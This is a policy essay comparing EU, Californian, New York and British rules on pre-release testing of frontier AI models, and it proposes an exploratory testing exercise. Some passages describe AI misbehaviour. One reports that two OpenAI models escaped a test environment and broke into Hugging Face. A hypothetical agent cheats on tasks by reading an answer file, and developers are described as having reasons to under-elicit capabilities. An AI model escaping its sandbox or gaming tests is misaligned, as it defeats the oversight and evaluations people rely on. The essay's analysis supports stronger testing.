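Suppose a developer tests how well its new model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the model scores 40 out of 100. The developer would meet a duty to test and report by running the test competently and disclosing the score. If the law instead imposed a duty to pass, with a limit of 30, the developer could not release the model until it had lowered the score to the limit.

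A legal duty to keep one's own promises falls between the two. For example, a developer publishes a policy not to release a model scoring above 30 without extra safeguards, and the law penalises it for breaking that policy. The developer can still raise the limit to 50 next year, although it may have to do so publicly.

A duty to pass gives developers a reason to test badly, since the same model might score lower, and so pass, if its developer put less effort into eliciting its capabilities. A duty only to test weakens that incentive because a high score would only embarrass the developer, but the law then has to define a competent test. The European Central Bank enforced a duty of this kind when it penalised two banks for inadequate assessments.

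### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to document the work. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks they must address.

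The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes four powers that the Commission's AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and obtain access to do so, order a developer to correct a failing, and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

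According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, about 80 times what the ECB charged Crédit Agricole. The Commission can fine a developer for neglecting its duties, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring an order.

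The Act sets no score that a model must achieve. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define in advance what level of risk they would accept, test against that level while trying hard to draw out the model's capabilities, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show compliance in some other way.

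The European regime therefore comes close to requiring models to pass evaluations, but the developer proposes the pass mark. The Commission can reject a lax pass mark, and it can restrict a model if an evaluation gives it serious, well-founded concern about a systemic risk. To restrict a model, it would have to defend its own judgement of the evidence, and it would face the same difficulties of elicitation and interpretation that government testers have met.

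It would have to do so with an evaluation unit that had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. At that staffing level, the whole unit could run about 14 such investigations at a time if it did nothing else. The Act does not require the Commission to test every model, so most of the evidence will come from the developers.

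In July, two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary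 of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Under SB 53, a developer's duty to test comes from its own framework, which must describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and which the law requires it to follow. The law does not list specific tests. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, does not report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. The developer may change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

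New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will therefore have colleagues who know how to examine a firm's risk management but probably know little about testing models.

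California and New York both considered requiring developers to meet a safety standard before releasing a model, but neither adopted the requirement. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's SB 53.

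In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government is left with CAISI's voluntary agreements.

| | Who tests | What can be penalised | From when | Duty to pass |
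|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developer; the Commission may also test | Neglected duties, refused access, ignored orders | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | No fixed score, but the Commission can restrict a model |
| California | Developer, under its own framework | Missing or false reports, unreported incidents, breaking its own framework | January 2026 | No |
| New York | Developer, under its own framework | Much the same | January 2027 | Removed by amendment |
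| US federal government | CAISI, by agreement | Nothing under the agreements | No date | No |
| Britain | AISI, by agreement | Nothing under the agreements | No date | No |

### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the intention. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The bill would have taken almost exactly the step from voluntary to binding testing that the exploratory approach requires, but the government never introduced it.

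Pressure for legislation grew on 14 September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator with the "teeth" to enforce the law, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's announcement. The committee was mostly concerned with how organisations use AI on people, for example to profile prisoners, recognise faces in public places or single out workers for discipline. The government could address many of these concerns without requiring anyone to test a new model before release.

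A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, dealt with testing directly. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several concern a duty to test and report: the government has no legal right of access to models, nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently, and developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents. Two other gaps, the lack of a definition of acceptable risk and of a power to stop a release, would have to be filled before developers could be required to pass tests. The committee noted that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

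The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a letter on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

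On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. The announcement by the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), says that Britain will seek agreement on them during its 2027 G20 presidency. It offers companies AISI's help with independent evaluation but does not require them to accept it. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that international agreement would come before dedicated domestic legislation.

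The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting a new law on advanced AI because it might deprive Britain of access to the best models. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Whether voluntary tests shaped the laws

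Government tests came too late to shape the main duties in the AI Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, when AISI was only beginning to test models before release. The Act cites no government test results. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is based on the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate without testing the model. California's higher threshold matches the one in Biden's 2023 order, so it did not come from test results either.

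Lawmakers had a practical reason to choose such a measure, since they could identify large models but did not know what score would indicate that a model was dangerous.

The code of practice came later, and its drafters had more experience to draw on. Its requirement for strong elicitation addresses a problem that AISI had met repeatedly, but developers and private evaluators had met it too, so AISI's work may not have been the source. The code's general design has a clearer precedent in developers' own safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would set risk thresholds, publish their safety frameworks and hold back models if they could not keep the risks within those thresholds.

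In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily as an industry practice, but that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. It therefore made the practice compulsory. Nathan Barnard had anticipated this move from voluntary practice to legal duty in his comparison with bank stress tests.

Lawmakers who copy what companies already do may adopt whatever most companies find convenient, whereas a supervisor that runs a common test can compare the participants and adopt the best method. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and tests, so two developers can both comply and still publish results that nobody can compare.

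In Britain, AISI's work has influenced policy but has not yet led to a testing law. Burnham told MPs that his intervention came partly from the institute, and he quoted its warning that AI capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript published by Byrne, 2026, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI had briefed him by letter the day before. It will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and these could eventually carry its methods into other countries' laws.

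### How AI testing compares with the banking cases

AI testing meets the four conditions from the banking cases to very different degrees in different places.

| Condition | EU | California and New York | US federal government | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written expectation | The Act and the code | State laws and developers' own frameworks | Voluntary agreements | Four broad principles, with technical standards to follow |
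| Power to enforce | Since August 2026 | California since January 2026, New York from 2027 | None through CAISI's agreements | None for AISI |
| Dated follow-up | 2025, 2026 and 2027 | With each new model, and regular reports | None | G20 talks in 2027, no date for a law |
| Lasting political support | So far, under pressure | In the states, with federal opposition | Lost in 2025 | Divided |

The EU meets the first three conditions best. From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had duties but faced no fines, and the Commission had said it would treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith. That year resembled an exploratory stage with a fixed end, but the Commission did not use it to set all developers a common test and compare the answers. It can now enforce good evaluation without the evidence such an exercise would have given it about what good evaluation looks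 like.

Political support in Europe is less secure than it looks from the dates in the law. Xinhua reported that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models began on time, but the delay shows that lawmakers can move a deadline even after writing it into law.

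Britain is in nearly the opposite position. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and three years' experience, and its tests have produced the kind of knowledge an exploratory exercise should. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this arrangement has been under threat.

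### Prudent sequencing or a stall

One argument for the government's approach is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and so beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts even though it wants legislation. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. If that happened, Britain would know less about how to carry out the tests it had made a legal duty. Common standards agreed through the G20 would also make it harder for a developer to avoid testing by favouring one country over another.

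Britain is meanwhile building the capacity it would need to enforce a law. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office. In his October speech, Narayan compared the task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833, recalling that earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports hiring experts but is a poor argument for delaying a law, because an Act of Parliament created the inspectors and gave them the right to enter factories.

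Those who think legislation has stalled can point out that, more than two years after the manifesto, the government has published neither a bill nor a date for one. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, responded to Burnham's announcement that "Principles are not laws." The delay is also hard to reconcile with AISI's own warning that oversight may fall behind, since a government that believes it has less time than it thought would normally speed up.

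Reynolds's remarks are stronger evidence for a stall. Under a policy of sequencing, testing would become compulsory once the methods or the international agreement were ready. Reynolds instead said that it should not become a legal duty. His main reason, the possible loss of access, will apply for as long as Britain depends on foreign models, even if AISI solves every problem of elicitation.

The objection also combines two kinds of access. A developer that sells to British customers would lose money by leaving. If it earned £500 million a year in Britain and a testing duty cost it £10 million, it would probably stay, which supports Byrne's reply, reported by Constantin, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. AISI's early access is less secure, because a developer earns little from granting it and could withdraw it without losing a customer. But Parliament could make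 early access a condition of sale, and the developer would then have to weigh the cost of testing against the £500 million. It might still release its models later in Britain than elsewhere, so the government is right to expect some disadvantage. The EU's experience since August should show how large that disadvantage is.

International agreement may not solve the problem either. Reynolds rightly said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*), but Britain cannot make the G20 agree by a particular date, and a G20 agreement would still need national laws to bind a developer. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has moved away from federal testing duties since 2025.

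The evidence up to early December favours the view that progress towards a legal duty to test AI before release has stalled. The strongest evidence against this is a clause that the government proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services from cyberattacks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, had told Parliament that month that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with new threats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, ministers could compel a test without a separate AI bill. However, the Prime Minister's Office did not mention such a power when it described the bill on 30 November, and a week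 later Reynolds argued against a legal duty to test.

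## How an exploratory AI exercise could be built to lead to binding rules

A government that gains the power to require tests still has to decide which test to set and when the results should start to have consequences. Suppose an authority can demand information from five large developers and wants a rule on how capable a model can be at cyberattacks before its developer has to add safeguards. It could build an exploratory exercise from seven parts, each addressing a weakness of the climate exercises.

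| Part | In this exercise | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow question | What share of 400 break-in tasks can an AI agent complete on a simulated network? | Scenarios covered whole economies for decades, and firms had to fill in much of the detail |
| Common protocol | All developers run the same tasks on the same reference model, then on their own newest model | Differences in method were mixed up with differences in risk |
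| Required data return | Attempts, computing power, tools and full logs for every task | A loss figure did not show how the bank had reached it |
| Independent re-running | Outside testers repeat 40 of each developer's 400 tasks | Supervisors could rarely check a projected loss |
| Private feedback | Each developer gets a list of faults to correct before the next round | The weakest banks changed their lending least |
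| Aggregate report | All five scores for the reference model, without names | Outsiders could not study individual results |
| Exit condition | A test of agreement, announced before the first round, for ending the exploratory stage | Nobody had said in advance which results would lead to a rule |

The authority can publish the scores for the reference model because they measure how well a developer tests, not what its products can do. It would run a round every three months to see whether developers improved. Because of what AISI's agents did in July 2026, outside testers would run their share on a network with no internet connection and watch the runs live.

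The European Commission's AI Office could probably demand much of this already. AISI would need a new law or the developers' consent.

### Five scores for one model

The reference model is open-weight, so every developer can test the same model. The first version of the protocol fixes the tasks and the scoring but lets each developer choose how many attempts the agent gets and which tools it may use, because the authority wants to see what developers do without instructions.

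In the first round, the five developers report that the reference model completes 12%, 18%, 25%, 40% and 60% of the tasks, a fivefold range. Luck could move a score by about five percentage points either way, so differences in method account for nearly all of the spread. British banks disagreed even more about their shared customers, but they had also given those customers different types of loan, a complication that using the same reference model removes.

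The scores also help the authority interpret what developers report about their own models. Suppose Developer A, which got 12% from the reference model, reports 20% for its newest model, while Developer E, which got 60%, reports 55%. Developer A's lower figure is weak evidence that its model is safer, because its method got only a fifth of Developer E's score from the same reference model. Developer A's model may well be the more capable of the two.

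The outside testers then look for the causes. When they repeat 40 of Developer A's tasks with Developer E's tools and number of attempts, the reference model completes 18 instead of 5. In Developer E's logs, they find that the agent cheated in a fifth of its successes by reading an answer file left on the network. Without those successes, Developer E's score falls from 60% to 48%. The authority therefore adds a minimum number of attempts, a standard set of tools and a check for cheating to the protocol, and the next three rounds go better.

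| Developer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 30% | 36% | 38% |
| B | 18% | 34% | 38% | 40% |
| C | 25% | 38% | 41% | 42% |
| D | 40% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| E | 60% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| Highest divided by lowest | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

### The exit condition

The authority announced at the start that a threshold may become binding once the spread stays below 1.5 in two successive rounds. The developers meet this condition in round 4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors set their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. The same precaution makes sense here because an authority that chose the figure afterwards could pick one that suited it.

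The condition works only if the exercise has enough tasks. If all five developers use the same method and the model has a 40% chance of succeeding at each task, luck alone would push the spread above 1.5 in roughly one round in seven with 100 tasks, but almost never with 400.

Agreement also does not prove that the scores are right. If all five developers adopted Developer A's original method, they might all report 12% and meet the condition. The authority should therefore also have outside testers evaluate the reference model using any technique they like. The developers' scores fail this check if the testers get more than 1.5 times the developers' median score.

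A threshold may bind at this point but does not have to, because even with a stable measurement, ministers or regulators must still decide how much ability is too much by considering what an attacker could do with a model at each level. A spread of just under 1.5 is also still wide. One developer might measure a model at 40% and another at 59%, so with a limit of 50% the result would depend on who ran the test. The authority would have to re-test any model that scored near the limit.

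### Why there has to be a fixed date

If meeting the exit condition were the only way to end the exploratory stage, any developer could prolong it. Suppose Developer A reports 12% again in round 4 while the others score between 40% and 49%. The spread rises to about 4, and the count of successful rounds starts again. Developer A may have been careless, or it may have realized that a bad score postpones the rule. The authority can disregard a score that outside testers cannot reproduce, but developers can also ask for another round, dispute the tasks or cite the unfinished exercise as a reason not to legislate.

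The authority therefore also sets a date 18 months after the first round. If the developers have not met the condition by then, procedural duties become binding anyway. Each developer must keep records of its tests, run the current protocol on every new model before release and report the results, and the authority can penalise any developer that does not. Before that date, the authority can compel a return but cannot penalise a poor one. Developer A can still delay the threshold, but gains much less by doing so. On that date, the authority should also have to publish a decision that either proposes a threshold or explains why the evidence does not support one.

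In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar combination of a condition and a date for delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. The Commission would first confirm that the technical standards companies needed to comply, or an adequate substitute, were available. The rules would then apply six months later to stand-alone systems and twelve months later to AI built into products, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Without that confirmation, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

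Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the national governments in the Council and the committees of the European Parliament both preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reason. The final law uses the Commission's latest possible dates, so lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start. If the standards had been ready in early October 2026, the rules for stand-alone systems could have applied eight months sooner.

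Companies reasonably want a date they can plan around. An AI exercise can partly meet that need by giving six months' notice of any threshold and by using a condition anyone can check. A developer can calculate the spread from five published scores, but would have had to guess when the Commission would call the standards ready.

Fixed dates can be postponed too. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules largely because the standards were late, but they had to pass a law to do it. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports that talks collapsed in late April, which briefly left the original deadline of 2 August 2026 in place. The amendments were in force by 29 July, four days before that deadline, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A date in law thus favors people who want the rule, because their opponents have to assemble a majority in time.

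The European delay is also a reason to attach the date to procedural duties. Lawmakers could argue that companies did not yet know how to comply with the high-risk rules, but it would be harder to argue this about keeping records and running a protocol that the same developers had already run several times.

### What the authority may do with the results

Developers will answer more candidly if they know how the authority may use their answers. The authority should promise, preferably in law, not to use a result from the exercise to fine a developer, restrict a model or set a stricter limit for that developer than for others. It should also keep the results out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information releases.

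Some of these protections have a precedent in the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that share signs of a cyberattack with the government or one another. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists protection from liability and antitrust law, and limits on public disclosure and on regulators' use of the information shared.

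The promise of no penalties should cover test results but not developers' conduct. It should not protect a developer that withholds or falsifies data, or anyone whose test harms outsiders. The authority should still be able to act on evidence it obtains elsewhere.

Imminent danger must also be an exception. If the exercise reveals that a model already on sale can shut down a hospital's computers after a few simple requests, the authority must be free to use its ordinary powers at once and to warn hospitals. To keep the exception narrow, a senior official should have to explain in writing why the danger cannot wait. The authority should penalise the developer only for failing to deal with the danger, because a penalty for the finding itself would discourage developers from looking for dangers.

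American environmental law has a similar exception. Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives the part of a fine that reflects a violation's seriousness if a company finds the problem itself, reports it within 21 days, corrects it, normally within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. The EPA can still recover what the company saved by breaking the law. If a factory saved $200,000 by not fitting a filter and would have owed another $500,000 for the violation's seriousness, it would pay at most $200,000.

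The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. According to figures quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused relief on those grounds fewer than a dozen times. An exception for danger apparently need not deter most participants, although the figures leave out companies that kept quiet because of it. The policy also rewards only voluntary discoveries, so an AI law would have to explicitly protect the results of a compulsory test.

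The American cyber law also shows the risk of putting an end date on the protection itself. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest renewal lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked it because he wants to add a provision on free speech.

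Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, the head of an association for sharing information on cyber threats, who had not seen "too much change" in sharing but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is only one person's impression, but a good reason to make the protection permanent for answers already given and put the end date on the exploratory stage instead. A developer that reports a weakness in round 2 should not have to worry that a later parliament will let its protection lapse.

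Outside testers also need protection, because a company can suspend their accounts or sue them over a damaging finding. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes legal protection for independent researchers, and more than 350 researchers and advocates backed the idea in an open letter, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protecting only testers who follow agreed rules, and warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

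### What sandboxes show

Regulators have more experience with sandboxes, in which a firm tests a new product under supervision. More than 50 countries have introduced them for financial technology. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms that entered the British sandbox raised 15% more capital afterwards and became 50% more likely to raise capital at all. They also survived longer and registered more patents. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law benefited less, which suggests that part of the gain came from the regulator's guidance.

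These results show that firms can benefit from being close to a regulator, but not whether the regulator learned anything or wrote better rules, which is the purpose of an exploratory exercise. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue also needs less help finding investors than a start-up does.

The AI Act requires national authorities to set up AI sandboxes, but lawmakers moved the deadline to August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) names capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the three challenges for these sandboxes. A compulsory exercise does not have to attract providers, but it still needs capable staff.

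### The case for binding at once

In eighteen months, a developer could release several dangerous models while the authority was still comparing scores. Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection cannot replace prevention where harm is irreversible, and an exploratory exercise mainly detects. In their model, when an attack can spread from one firm to another, each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to the others. This is a reason not to rely on firms to protect themselves. The model supports having a rule, but its numbers are only illustrative, so they don't show how strict the rule should be.

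An immature test cannot distinguish a 0.02% chance that a model is dangerous from a 2% chance, so it is a weak basis for deciding which models to hold back. A government in a hurry could still adopt the method that gives the highest scores, which in round 1 is Developer E's, and hold back any model above a limit. Some harmless models would fail, but that might be worth it. For example, if holding back a model costs £100 million and releasing a dangerous one would do £50 billion of harm, holding it back pays when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.2%. But with a large enough imagined harm, the same calculation would justify blocking almost any model.

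The argument is much stronger for process duties, which do not depend on a reliable score. The EU and California already impose some, and an exploratory exercise should leave them in force. Where no such law exists, a government that thinks it has little time could make the process duties binding from the first round and leave only the threshold exploratory. If there is good evidence that a particular ability could cause a catastrophe, a limit that expires unless lawmakers renew it would be better than waiting for five developers to agree.

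### Costs, bad protocols and too few testers

Small developers would find the exercise expensive. If each attempt at a task costs $25 and the agent gets ten attempts, 400 tasks cost $100,000. Testing both the reference model and the developer's own model in each of four rounds costs $800,000. This is 0.004% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $4 million.

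The authority could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as California's law does for its main duties, and pay to test any unusually capable model from a small developer. A small company could still release a dangerous model that the authority may not know to look for.

A common protocol could also make a bad method hard to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that companies may optimise for whatever an audit measures, and that standards usually take years to update while AI changes in months. It recommends keeping goals stable while letting practices change. A law could follow this advice by requiring developers to run "the current protocol" and making each version expire after a year. The expiry would prevent a repeat of what happened at the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which left its model in place without updating it. Developers would run the old and new versions side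 by side for one round to keep results comparable.

Developers might also train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. The authority could keep some tasks secret and have only outside testers run them. It could also put distinctive markers in the others, so that testers could later check whether a model had seen those tasks in training. Unstructured red-teaming should continue alongside the protocol, because a fixed list of tasks will miss dangers that nobody thought to include.

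The shortage of skilled testers is harder to solve. PPC Land reports that the European Commission estimated the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its wider tasks under the amended AI Act, 38 of them in new posts. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests accrediting auditors and training academic researchers to work part-time, and warns that demanding more audits than the market can supply encourages corner-cutting.

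Re-running a random sample of 40 of a developer's 400 tasks reduces the work by 90% and can expose widespread misreporting, but it may miss a few carefully chosen lies. If the developer has misreported 40 results, the sample will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If it has misreported only four, the sample will include at least one about a third of the time. Testers would also have to check the logs, since a model may solve a task one day and fail it the next. An authority that cannot hire enough people even for this should test fewer abilities and keep re-running a sample, because without re-running it would know only what developers told it.

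### The case for never binding

Some governments may prefer to keep tests permanently free of penalties. Once a score can block a release, developers have a reason to put less effort into elicitation, and the authority may lose the candid results that made the exercise useful. Some banks seem to have adjusted their models in a European capital test that had no pass mark. Developers already cooperate with voluntary tests, even after embarrassing findings. Customers and insurers can also insist on evidence of safety, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI for sectors such as health and defence. The paper acknowledges that a direct mandate could burden developers without a matching gain in safety.

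But customers have little influence over a developer that does not depend on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a company that does not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing its models. In banking, the institutions with the weakest risk management seem to have changed least when nothing compelled them to.

The danger of losing candid results is more serious. A government can reduce it by making only settled measures binding and continuing to explore new risks without penalties, much as the Bank of England kept its exploratory exercises separate from its capital tests. If developers' scores for some ability still differ threefold after two years, any threshold would be arbitrary, so the government should not impose one. It should still require developers to run the test, keep the logs and report the results, since they can do this honestly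 without knowing which score is safe.
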